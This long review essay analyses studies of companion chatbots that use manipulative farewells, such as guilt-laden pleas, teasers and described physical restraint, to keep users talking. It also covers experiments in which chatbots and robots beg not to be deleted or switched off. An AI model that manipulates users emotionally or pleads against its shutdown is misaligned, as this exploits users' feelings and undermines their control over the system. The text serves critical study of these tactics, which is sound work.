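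Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The examples below are replies the team later reused in its experiments, except for the last, which is a description. The counts follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Tactic | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
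| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 58 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The chatbot grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said goodbye. | 12 |

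Some replies used more than one tactic, so the counts add up to 401, although only 374 replies were manipulative.

The researchers use "emotional neglect" for replies implying that leaving hurts the chatbot, and the example is clearly a plea. "Fear of missing out" replies are teasers and involve no distress. Pleading replies made up only about 8 percent of replies from the five apps that used any of the six tactics, though press reports often give a single figure for all six.

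Across those five apps, 37 percent of replies (374 of 1,000) were manipulative. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 27 percent on Character.ai and 14 percent on Chai. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced no manipulative replies, and the researchers left it out of the average. The abstract wrongly gives 37 percent as the rate for all 1,200 farewells, which include Flourish's. The rate for all 1,200 is 31 percent.

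The share was 43 percent in an early version of the paper. The later version's results section doesn't explain the change, and its discussion still has the phrase "nearly half", possibly left over from the earlier draft.

The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so the researchers argue that they are part of the apps' default behavior. That doesn't show that anyone designed them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters picked at random, and a character written as a jealous lover might try to keep the user from leaving because that is its role. The researchers leave open whether the replies come from the companies' instructions, the way the models were trained or something else.

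### Saying goodbye to Jessie

The researchers ran three experiments to test whether such replies keep people talking. They preregistered all three, meaning they published their analysis plans beforehand. The samples total 3,458 US adults, slightly more than the 3,300 given in the abstract.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4. They then read that the required time was over and that they would now say goodbye. Each person chose and sent one of three farewells, such as "I'm going to head off now". They knew that after Jessie's reply they could leave or keep chatting for as long as they wanted, although the researchers capped the extra time at ten minutes.

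The researchers randomly assigned each person a reply. The control group read, "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." Each of the other groups read one of the first five examples in the table above. A button for ending the conversation then appeared, and the researchers recorded how long people stayed and how much they wrote. People earned 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't know this, so they weren't staying for the money.

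| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect (the plea) | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Fear of missing out (the teaser) | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

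All five replies clearly beat the control on every measure. The plea kept people for an average of 26 extra seconds, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 39. Its averages were the lowest of the five, though nearly the same as those for "premature exit". The teaser kept people for 82 extra seconds, 56 more than the plea (95 percent interval 36 to 76).

People who read the plea sent 0.93 messages on average. The standard deviation was 2.2, more than twice the average, so a minority must have written most of the messages.

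*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast report that includes an interview with De Freitas, attributes the teaser's success to people often recognizing guilt and coercion and putting up their guard. That may be true, but the teaser also gave users a practical reason to reply. Jessie said it had one more thing to say and then waited, so anyone who wanted to hear it had to write back. "Please don't leave, I need you!" didn't give users that reason to reply because it held no information back.

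The control reply causes a similar problem. It wishes the user a peaceful day, which closes the conversation, while the other five replies leave it open. Some of the plea's 26 seconds may therefore have come from users feeling awkward about leaving a remark unanswered. A friendly reply with no distress, such as "Bye! What are you doing tonight?", would have been a useful comparison, as would a robot that remarks on its battery in the switch-off experiments.

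Jessie sometimes kept pleading when people wrote back. After one participant had already said they were leaving, Jessie wrote "Don't I matter to you at all?" and "I fear being left alone again". The participant assured Jessie that it had been "more than enough" and told it to take care of itself.

### What "14 times" means

The abstract says that manipulative farewells boosted engagement by up to 14 times, and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) repeats the figure. It applies to one measure, the number of messages, and to one tactic, the teaser. It also seems to be the size of the increase, not the ratio between the two groups:

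(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

People who read the teaser sent almost 16 times as many messages as the control group, which is between 14 and 15 times *more*. The paper's other main figures, 6 times more words and 5 times longer in the chat, are consistent with measuring the increase over the control group in the same way.

The multiple is so large because almost nobody in the control group wrote anything after the goodbye. That group sent about 23 messages per hundred people, compared with 360 after the teaser and 93 after the plea. People who got the plea sent about four times as many messages as the control group and stayed 2.6 times as long, but this added less than one message and less than half a minute per person.

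### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Afterward, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt right after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then used *mediation analysis*, which checks whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly also stayed longer or wrote more.

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed and wrote more after the teaser, but it shortened their engagement after the plea. The researchers suggest that Jessie's neediness put people off. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects.

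So a company that measures only engagement could mistake annoyance for interest. Replies to the plea such as "Are you threatening me?" and "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol" count as engagement because each adds a message, more words and a few more seconds to the conversation.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, 50 for each tactic. These are the percentages of people who responded politely, showed curiosity or reacted negatively. One person could do more than one of these:

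| Jessie's reply | Polite | Curious | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional neglect (the plea) | 54 | 2 | 21 |
| Premature exit | 55 | 11 | 6 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 39 | 24 | 11 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 44 | 13 | 33 |
| Fear of missing out (the teaser) | 22 | 100 | 4 |

Three quarters of the people in these conversations repeated that they were leaving. Many were trying to leave politely rather than stay.

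Politeness may best explain the plea's effect. None of the four feelings accounts for the 26 extra seconds, since anger wasn't linked to time and curiosity's effect was in the opposite direction. More than half of the people who answered the plea did so politely, and a polite second goodbye takes about that long. But the researchers didn't ask people whether they had felt obliged to be polite, so they couldn't include this in the mediation analysis.

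The finding about guilt is less surprising given how the two experiments differed. Wieringa's participants felt guiltier when a robot cried as they shook it, but they appeared to be hurting it. Jessie's users were only leaving a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier, and had been told to say goodbye. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter much after such a short acquaintance, and they suggest that it might in longer relationships.

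Mediation analysis can't prove that a feeling caused someone to stay, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. People also rated their feelings only after the conversation ended, so someone who had spent two minutes arguing with Jessie might remember being angrier at the start than they were.

### Five minutes or fifteen

To test whether the length of the conversation mattered, the second experiment had 1,160 people chat with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes before getting either the control reply or the teaser. The teaser again increased time, messages and words, and worked about equally well after short and long chats. The researchers didn't include the plea, so the experiment can't show whether pleading works better once people know a chatbot well. Even the 15-minute chats were also very short compared with the months that some users spend with a companion.

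This experiment gives better evidence that enjoyment didn't keep people talking. People who read the teaser expected to enjoy continuing about as much as the control group did (57 and 58 points out of 100 after the long chat), but they were more curious (68 versus 52).

Even so, people's curiosity ratings accounted for only about 6 or 7 seconds of the extra time in the statistical model. The total was probably much larger, since the same teaser had added 82 seconds in the first experiment. People may not have remembered their curiosity accurately, or they may have replied almost automatically when Jessie said there was one more thing.

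According to De Freitas's summary, people were also less likely to continue out of curiosity if they thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them, which he describes as a mental defense. That defense might make a teaser less effective on users who have seen it many times, but the experiments tested only one goodbye per person.

### What the company risks

The third experiment looked at what manipulative replies might cost a company. The researchers asked 1,137 people to imagine using an app made by a fictional company called Companiona. They read a goodbye and one of the same five replies, or a blander control ("Okay. That's all for now"). They then rated, on 100-point scales, how likely they were to stop using the app, how likely they were to warn others or complain publicly, and what legal consequences the company should face:

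| Reply | Would quit | Would spread bad word of mouth | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out (the teaser) | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect (the plea) | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |

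The plea made people much more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and its effects were almost as bad as those of the chatbot grabbing the user's arm. The teaser had no significant negative effect on any of the four scales. Taken with the first experiment, these results mean that the plea kept users in the app for less extra time than the teaser did and annoyed them far more.

The experiment only partly supports De Freitas's remark, quoted by Karpas, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses a teaser. Asked how manipulative the replies were, people rated all five, including the teaser, as significantly more manipulative than the control. They noticed that the teaser was manipulative but didn't seem to mind it enough to quit.

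Participants rated an app they had never used, imagining a relationship with it after reading a single exchange with no friendly conversation before it. "I exist solely for you" may sound more alarming from an unfamiliar chatbot than from one they had used for two years. The researchers also didn't check whether people actually quit an app after such a reply. The control reply was rather curt, which may have made people like the app less and so made the plea seem less damaging to their opinion of the app than it is.

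Outside the questionnaires, a participant in the first experiment posted Jessie's reply on Reddit, and others there called the replies they got "clingy", "whiny" or "possessive". One wrote that it was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left. People who were amused or touched had less reason to post, so the thread can't show how common the negative reactions were.

The audit found more pleas than teasers (79 against 58), which is odd if pleas work less well and have bigger downsides. A company that had tuned its chatbots' goodbyes to keep people talking should have ended up with mostly teasers. This is a reason to suspect that many of the pleas weren't planned, but a weak one, because pleas may work better on people who are attached to their companions, and a company could see that in its own data.

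### Asking not to be deleted

A companion chatbot loses nothing when its user leaves for the evening, even within the fiction of its character. A closer parallel to Nao's plea would be a chatbot that asks its user not to delete or replace it. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment comparing what people do with and without such a plea from a language-model chatbot. The evidence so far comes mostly from users' own accounts.

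For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything" and wonder whether to keep the app.

When another woman tried to break up with a possessive companion on Character.ai, it begged her not to leave and threatened to kill itself if she did. She told the interviewer that this scared her a lot, even though she knew it wasn't a real person, and that she was afraid to try another relationship with an AI. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book the woman hadn't read, so the threat may have come from the role rather than anything the company intended.

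Both women's relationships with their companions ended despite the appeals. The first woman's doubts suggest that a farewell can make someone reconsider, which is hard to see in an experiment where everyone leaves within ten minutes. But she was describing a conversation from several years earlier, and nobody knows what she would have done if the chatbot had simply wished her luck.

Other people in the study described giving in to smaller appeals. One woman said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it. It repeatedly asked whether she really did, and she kept swearing that she did. When a man said he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Unlike Jessie's users, these people had spent months with their companions and often felt responsible for them. Chen and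 Hiniker recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so the participants may have been more attached, or more troubled, than most users.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) also discusses guilt about deleting a companion and reports of companions saying that deletion would hurt or frighten them. If guilt matters anywhere, it probably matters when a user is deleting a chatbot that says it will suffer.

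One existing procedure comes close to what an experiment would need. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants learned at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. The researchers used this choice as a sign of attachment.

An experimenter could test whether a plea works by having people chat with an AI for a month and then decide whether to delete it. The AI would ask one group not to delete it, say a warm goodbye to the second, and ask the third an unrelated question, so that the plea wouldn't be the only reply that left the conversation open. Participants should also have to give up something to keep the AI, such as part of their payment. Otherwise, keeping it would be as easy as leaving Nao switched on was for Horstmann's students.

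## How large the effects are and what changes them

Few experiments with pleading machines have both a comparison group that hears no plea and a disadvantage to giving in. The table covers the experiments that recorded whether each person gave in to a distress display, and its last column gives the risk difference.

| Experiment, and what giving in meant | People with / without display | Display | Comparison | Cost of giving in | Gave in with display | Gave in without | Difference (points) |
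|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues: left Nao on | 43 / 42 | Begs and says it is scared | Silent Nao | None | 30% | 2% | 28 |
| Briggs and Scheutz, first experiment: spared the red tower | 10 / 10 | Protests and sobs | Obedient Nao | Fewer cans knocked down | 40% | 0% | 40 |
| Slater and colleagues: stopped giving shocks early | 23 / 11 | Virtual woman protests aloud | Text answers, no protest | Breaking off the experiment | 26% | 0% | 26 |
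| Moshkina: moved at the first mention of evacuating | 27 / 14 | Nervous or frightened Nao | Calm Nao | None | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| Tan and colleagues: said they had intervened | 32 / 16 | Cozmo looks sad, then shuts down or gets angry | Cozmo ignores the abuse | Confronting a stranger | 56% | 56% | 0 |
| Connolly and colleagues: intervened | 30 in all | Bystander robots look sad | Bystander robots don't react | Confronting a stranger | More | Fewer | Unknown |
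| Radboud University: chose the boring task | Unknown | Shaken robot makes pitiful sounds | Silent robot | More time on a boring task | Most | Few | Unknown |
| Later tower experiments: spared the red tower | 96 / none | Robot protests | None | Fewer cans knocked down | 43% | – | – |
| Őrsi and colleagues: did not switch Nao off | 106 / none | Says it is afraid of the dark | None | Disobeying an instruction | 33% at most | – | – |
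| Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues: stopped giving shocks early | 40 / none | Virtual man receives shocks | None | Breaking off the experiment | 15% | – | – |
| Bartneck and Hu: stopped giving a Lego robot shocks | 20 / none | Begs and shakes | None | Defying an insistent experimenter | 0% | – | – |
| iCat in the Netherlands: left it on | 38 / none | Begs | None | Disobeying an instruction | 0% | – | – |
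| iCat or Robovie in Kyoto: left it on | 62 / none | Begs | None | Disobeying an instruction | 0% | – | – |

The row for Tan's experiment combines the two groups in which Cozmo reacted to the abuse. The share of participants who said they had intervened was the same in these groups as in the group whose Cozmo did not react, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about -30 to +30 percentage points.

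### Why an average would mislead

Four of the five differences lie between 26 and 40 points, but they don't establish a general rate of about three people in ten changing what they do because of a machine's distress, since the experiments measured different behaviors. People could leave Nao on by doing nothing, but to stop shocking Slater's virtual woman, they had to break off an experiment with a researcher sitting beside them. Some of the differences are also very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Slater's difference, calculated with a method suited to small groups, runs from about −3 to 46 points.

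The five differences in the table average about 25 points, but that average also leaves out the clearest failures. None of the 120 people in the experiments with the Lego robot, the iCat and Robovie gave in to the begging. Those experiments had no comparison group, but no fewer people could have given in to a silent robot, so the most generous estimate of the begging's effect on their choices is zero. Counting the three experiments as zeros lowers the average to about 15 points.

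Neither number describes a real situation. Researchers choose whether an experimenter insists, how much people lose by giving in to the robot, and how desperate the robot sounds, so an average mostly reflects the situations they happened to pick. If the next ten laboratories all had an experimenter insist, the average would probably fall even if people hadn't changed.

The 28-point effect from Horstmann and colleagues is the most useful single figure because they randomly assigned people and had by far the largest comparison group. It applies to a robot that people could leave on without giving anything up.

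### How many people it takes to find a moderator

A moderator is harder to detect than the effect it changes. Suppose *N* people are split evenly between a plea and silence, and their outcomes have variance σ². The variance of the difference between the two groups is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

To find out whether friendliness changes the plea's effect, a researcher has to compare two such differences, one among people who met a friendly robot and one among the rest. Each comes from only half the people and has a variance of 8σ²/N, so the variance of the comparison is

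8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

That is four times as large, so a researcher would need four times as many people to detect a change as big as the plea's own effect, and 16 times as many to detect one half as big. Horstmann's experiment had 85 people and would have needed roughly 1,360 to have the same chance of detecting that friendliness adds or removes 14 of the 28 points. The largest experiment in the table had 106.

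Most claims about what strengthens or weakens a plea should be treated as guesses. Claims based on random assignment at least come from comparing similar groups of people, while the others may reflect differences between people or laboratories.

### Orders and costs

An order seems to weaken a plea, though not all the results in the table fit this pattern. Nobody gave in to the plea when an experimenter insisted on shocks, or when users had instructions to switch off the iCat or Robovie, but 30 percent did when switching the robot off was optional. However, up to a third of the students in Debrecen didn't simply carry out their instruction. Either instructions matter less than the iCat results suggest, or most of those students were only asking for help.

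None of these experiments randomly assigned people to either an order or a free choice, so the evidence on pressure comes entirely from comparing experiments that used different robots, pleas and countries. The best reason to think pressure matters is Milgram's experiments with a human learner. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 participants obeyed fully, compared with 9 of 40 when he gave his orders by telephone, though Milgram ran the two versions at different times.

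Nobody varied how much people lost by giving in, either. In most of the experiments they lost almost nothing, which probably makes people look more generous toward machines than they would be if they had something to lose. Radboud University describes an exception, in which most people accepted more of a boring task to avoid shaking a crying robot. A display of distress can apparently outweigh a small inconvenience, but nobody knows how quickly its influence fades as people have more to lose.

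Comparing rows of the table doesn't help much to explain what changes the effects, because participants faced different decisions. Cozmo's distress made no difference to people who were deciding whether to confront a stranger for hurting it, rather than whether to hurt it themselves. The result is therefore only weak evidence that social discomfort is hard to overcome.

### Friendliness and surprise

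Two experiments had opposite results on whether people wait longer to switch off a friendly robot. People took about 25 seconds to switch off an agreeable iCat and 13 to switch off a disagreeable one. Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned people to a friendly or a businesslike Nao. Among those who tried to switch it off, whether or not it had pleaded, people waited an average of 5.5 seconds with the friendly version and 8.7 with the businesslike one, a difference that was just significant (p = .045).

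The two results may not conflict, because the unfriendly robots were unfriendly in different ways. The disagreeable iCat insisted on having its turn, while the businesslike Nao was polite but distant. People may switch off a rude robot faster than a polite one, whether or not the polite one is chatty. An experiment with a rude, a polite and a chatty robot, all making the same plea, would test this. The two experiments also timed people differently, and most of the difference in the Nao experiment came from a single group of 14.

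Neither experiment shows that friendliness makes people more likely to give in. Liking the robot doesn't seem to explain the hesitation. In Horstmann's mediation analysis, Nao's perceived likability accounted for only about half a second of the difference between its two versions, and the confidence interval included zero.

Horstmann's team attributed the long waits to surprise but didn't measure surprise or vary it separately from friendliness. In Debrecen, about half the students mentioned surprise afterward, but Őrsi and colleagues don't report whether those students were more likely to leave Nao on. Having the same person hear the plea on several days would be a simple test. If the plea works mainly by surprise, it should lose most of its effect the second time.

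### Looking human

Researchers have directly compared robots with different bodies, but with too few people to tell reliably whether the body matters. In the tower experiments, 31 percent of students spared the tower when a Nao protested, compared with 21 percent when the protesting robot was the wheeled Create. An 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size would require about 300 people per group, and Briggs's team had 13 and 14. In Kyoto, people hesitated for about as long with a robotic cat's head as with a robot that had a humanlike body.

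Appearance seems to matter more for what people feel and say than for what they do. Viewers were angrier when a humanoid robot was kicked than when a spiderlike one was dismantled, although the people in the videos also behaved differently. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), about a study by Sari Nijssen and colleagues, reports that people facing moral dilemmas give robots moral value under certain conditions. Nijssen warns that a human-looking robot can cause feelings that conflict with its purpose. But hypothetical dilemmas have no real consequences, and people may not act on what they say in them.

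People can feel sympathy for a robot that doesn't look human. Horstmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot. Viewers became more physiologically aroused and expressed concern for it. In a later brain-imaging study, people showed similar activity in regions that process emotion whether they watched a person or Pleo being mistreated.

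Reviews of the wider research on humanlike robots don't settle the question. According to Őrsi and colleagues, a 2021 *meta-analysis* (a study that combines the results of many others) by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found that researchers had most often studied likeability, intelligence, safety, trust, acceptance, empathy, activation, pleasure, task performance and social behavior. That list doesn't include giving in to a plea, and the friendly Nao shows that making a robot more likable doesn't necessarily make its pleas more effective. Őrsi and colleagues also describe the effects of anthropomorphism on how people deal with robots as somewhat inconclusive.

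### Believing the robot acts on its own

The evidence that people yield more to a robot they think is autonomous is a correlation in one group of 13 students, and the correlation didn't reappear in the next experiment.

Briggs and Scheutz also found that students who had seen two Naos rated the one they commanded as more autonomous than students who had seen only one, but thought it understood less (5.9 against 8.3 on a nine-point scale). Autonomy and understanding are both signs of a capable mind, so if people yield to a machine that seems to have one, it isn't obvious which rating should predict whether they yield.

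An experimenter could vary the belief that the robot is autonomous by telling half the participants beforehand that a person in the next room chooses its lines, and the other half that software does. If the plea still worked in the first group, belief in autonomy would not be necessary. But participants might treat a plea from a known operator as a request from a person, so the experimenter would have to ask them whose wishes they thought they were respecting.

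### Attitudes to robots

People with negative attitudes to robots seem less responsive to robots' pleas. Experiments by Horstmann, Őrsi and Spatola all suggest this, and findings on most of the other proposed moderators are less consistent. But the researchers didn't assign participants' attitudes, so something else could explain the difference, and each result has its own problems.

In the Debrecen experiment, the relationship between negative attitudes and switching Nao off appeared only in a statistical model that the researchers reached after trying several. The attitude scale was also unreliable. *Cronbach's alpha* measures how consistently people answer the questions on a scale. The maximum is 1, and about .7 is commonly the lowest acceptable value. Alpha was .51 for the negative-attitude questions and rose above .6 after the researchers dropped one. An unreliable scale makes the one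 positive result harder to trust. It also tends to hide real relationships, so attitudes may still matter even though the study found no simple difference between students who did and didn't switch Nao off.

Horstmann and colleagues found that people with less negative attitudes responded more to both the robot's plea and its style. Those whose attitudes were one standard deviation less negative than average waited about 11 seconds longer for the businesslike Nao than for the friendly one, while style made no clear difference to those with more negative attitudes. People who like robots may pay more attention to whatever a robot does, rather than being especially sensitive to its distress. The same few very long waits could also have produced both results.

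### Empathy, age and gender

Two experiments had opposite results on which kind of empathy matters. In Darling's experiment, people with more empathic concern took longer to hit a toy robot, and personal distress made no significant difference. In Cheetham's brain-imaging study of the virtual Milgram learner, students who scored higher on personal distress responded more strongly to her pain, and empathic concern did not predict their response.

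Both findings could be true, since personal distress may drive the immediate reaction to a scream, while concern for others affects what people do when they have time to think. Darling's result deserves more weight because it comes from 101 people instead of 16 and concerns behavior. But her Hexbug showed no distress, and neither experiment tested whether empathic people are more likely to give in to a plea. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to a pleading or a silent robot and checking whether the plea affects those who score high on empathy more.

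The experiments provide almost no evidence about how age changes the effects among adults, because most participants were students in their early twenties. In the Robovie study, 15-year-olds objected less than younger children to putting the robot in the closet, but none of the children had a decision to make.

Women reported more discomfort than men when Briggs and Scheutz asked the 27 students in their second and third tower experiments how comfortable they had felt ordering Nao to knock down the red tower. Women averaged 3.0 on a nine-point scale and men 4.9, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Women were also less inclined than men to think that robots have, or soon will have, desires and goals of their own (3.3 against 5.3), so belief in a robot's mind doesn't seem to explain their discomfort. The researchers report gender differences in ratings but not in who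 spared the tower.

Bartneck and Hu added gender to their analysis of people smashing robots with a hammer only after noticing that women did it differently. Splitting people by gender left five to nine in each group. Gender was related to how intelligent the robot seemed and how many pieces it broke into, but not to how many times people hit it. A pattern spotted this way needs new data to confirm it, and the robot in this study didn't plead. In Saunderson and Nejat's larger experiment, which used a jelly bean guessing task, neither age nor gender made a significant difference to how far a robot swayed people.

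### Weaknesses that the experiments share

Small samples make effects look too large when researchers and journals favor significant results. The first tower experiment shows why. With ten students in each group, no difference smaller than 40 points could have been significant, even on the one-sided test. If three students had spared the tower after a protest and none without one, the p-value would have been

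C(10, 3) / C(20, 3) = 120 / 1,140 ≈ .105

If the protest really changed the decisions of two in ten students, the experiment's result could have been statistically significant only if it overestimated the effect.

Relying on students makes it hard to apply the percentages to everyone else. Horstmann and colleagues note that most of their students were taking technical courses. In their data, people who were enthusiastic about technology seemed to hesitate longer after a plea, so a less technical group might have hesitated less. But engineering students may also find it easier to remember that a frightened robot is playing a recording, in which case other people might hesitate more. Researchers would need to test other groups to learn which way the sample biases the result. Older adults and people who live alone would be especially worth studying, because companies market companion robots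 to them.

Nearly all of these experiments measured one decision after a single short encounter, often with the first humanoid robot the person had met. They are therefore weak evidence that machines can have a lasting emotional influence on people. People might learn to ignore a robot that begs every evening, or they might grow attached to it and find it harder to refuse. Horstmann and colleagues suggest comparing people who switch a robot off after every session with people whose robot stays on or shuts itself down. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, also recommends long-term studies in real-world settings. It calls for standard definitions and measures, which would help here too, since researchers haven't even agreed on when to start timing hesitation.

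Participants also try to work out what the experimenter wants, using cues that psychologists call *demand characteristics*. A person who hears Nao beg in a room full of cameras may decide that the experimenter wants a considerate response, which would inflate the share who left it on, which was 30 percent. Someone told to shock a Lego robot may decide that the experimenter wants the task finished, which would help explain why nobody refused. People will do surprising things because a study seems to call for them. Őrsi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot persuaded participants to undress for a fake medical examination, apparently without looking frightened or sad.

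When participants guess a study's purpose, their questionnaire answers are the results most likely to be biased, because it takes no effort to report the guilt or discomfort that the researcher seems to be looking for. The problem is smaller when giving in to the plea means spending longer on something boring. Testing pleas in people's homes or workplaces, where they are less conscious of being observed, would reduce it further.

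Finally, researchers have rarely repeated one another's experiments. No experiment in the table repeats Horstmann's comparison of a pleading Nao with a silent one. The Debrecen experiment used the same plea but added an instruction and had no silent robot for comparison. Briggs's team repeated one of its own tower experiments almost exactly, but with too few people to settle much.

The lack of replications casts much more doubt on the findings about what changes the effect's size than on the basic finding that a display can change a choice. Different teams found the basic effect with a frightened Nao, a sobbing Nao and a virtual woman, and a flaw in one design is unlikely to explain all the results. The link between empathy and a robot's story, the greater effect of pleas on people who like robots, and people's long hesitation after a businesslike robot begs each depend largely on one modest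 experiment, and a second experiment could easily overturn any of them.

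## Why people yield, and whether the appeal is manipulation

A machine's distress can change what someone does for reasons that have little to do with sympathy. At least seven explanations fit some of the results. Several may be true of the same person, but each leads to a different expectation:

| People yield because... | What should then happen |
|---|---|
| They respond to social cues automatically | Pleas work even on people who are sure the machine feels nothing |
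| They believe for a moment that it feels something | People who credit the machine with feelings yield more often |
| Seeing it harmed makes them credit it with a mind | People become reluctant to hurt a silent machine too |
| They are being polite | A calm request works about as well as a frightened one, if giving in costs little |
| They are curious | Any surprise works, and the effect wears off |
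| They are afraid of breaking something | People are just as careful with a silent machine, unless the plea sounds like a warning |
| They want to please the experimenter | People do whatever the experimenter seems to want, kind or cruel |

No experiment has tested all seven against each other. The evidence comes from comparing experiments and from what people said afterward.

### Feeling sorry for something that feels nothing

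The first explanation, which applies the media equation to pleas, is that people respond to a begging voice as they would to a person, whatever they think is speaking.

This explanation fits what people feel. Slater's participants knew the woman they were shocking was virtual, but their hearts still beat faster as she protested. For *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Katie Riddoch and Emily Cross told 65 people in Glasgow to hit Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimeters tall, and then interviewed them. Twenty-four described a conflict between knowing Pepper was only a machine and feeling upset, stressed or anxious. Pepper had mostly asked them what to put on a shopping list and hadn't begged for anything.

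It explains people's actions less well. All but three of the 65 stood up to hit the robot, and the experimenter then stopped them. Most people who heard Nao beg still tried to switch it off. If the response is automatic, people can evidently override it, and something else has to explain why some do and others don't.

There is little evidence that people yield because they believe the machine has feelings. In the Glasgow interviews, 33 people spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, but at least 30 of them were willing to hit it. The experimenter had told them to, so a belief in Pepper's feelings might influence people more when they can choose freely. In the tower experiments, where students had more freedom, those who spared the tower rated Nao as more autonomous in one group but not in the next.

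Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, in *Pay Them No Mind*, come closer to showing that belief has an effect, because they tried to change how much of a mind people saw in a robot. Changing *explicit* mind perception, the judgment people make when they think about the question, altered how acceptable they found abuse of the robot. The results for *implicit* mind perception, which is quicker and less deliberate, were inconclusive. This limits what the study shows about pleas, because a passing belief in the seconds after one would presumably be implicit. Finding abuse unacceptable is also easier than giving something up to prevent it.

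### The harm-made mind

People might also start to see a mind in a machine because someone is hurting it. *The Harm-Made Mind* reports four experiments in which people credited a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state with more of a mind after learning that someone had harmed the victim on purpose. In a fifth experiment, people credited conscious victims with less of a mind after such harm.

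The usual explanation is *dyadic morality*, the theory that people understand every wrong as involving one party who intends it and another who suffers it. If they see an obvious villain but no obvious victim, they assume that whatever the villain attacked can suffer.

The effect is real but small. When Wieringa and colleagues had people read about the robot George, they asked whether he could feel pain, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

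| George | First experiment: cared for / stabbed | Second experiment: cared for / stabbed |
|---|---|---|
| Can show emotions | 2.61 / 2.95 | 2.14 / 2.73 |
| Has no emotional abilities | 1.84 / 2.09 | 1.34 / 1.57 |

All eight averages are below the midpoint, so stabbing George mostly made people disagree less strongly with the idea that he could feel pain. Describing him as able to show emotions affected the averages more than stabbing him did (partial eta squared of .08 and .14, compared with .01 and .02).

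Harm made George seem more capable of pain, which raised people's ratings of his mind in general by 0.13 points in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. But harm also lowered those ratings by 0.18 and 0.21 points in some other way, so overall they hardly changed.

Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may deny a victim's mind to make the harm seem justified, much as many people deny that the animals they eat have minds. Or readers may have reacted to the stabbing at once and then, with plenty of time to think, reminded themselves that George was a machine.

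The first suggestion matters for the pleading experiments because a student who orders Nao to knock down its tower is responsible for the act. That student has more reason to decide that nobody is suffering than Wieringa's readers, who only read about Dr. Richardson's cruelty. According to *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, people see more of a mind in a robot when they take the perspective of the person helping it, so the students who spared the tower may have found Nao more autonomous because they had spared it.

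Kuster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed 253 people pictures of human and robotic characters and found that they attributed more mind to victims who were visibly harmed. This effect, the harm-made mind, has two further problems as an explanation of why pleas work. If harm alone were enough, people should have hesitated to shake Wieringa's silent robot, but most had no difficulty doing so. A plea also usually comes before the harm; Nao, for example, was unharmed when it begged.

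The effect could still play a part if the plea makes the act look harmful. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that many participants saw nothing harmful in switching Nao off unless it objected. People are used to switching off a device when they have finished with it. A frightened objection may make the robot seem like a victim, and people may then think it slightly more likely to have a mind. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

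### Manners, curiosity and caution

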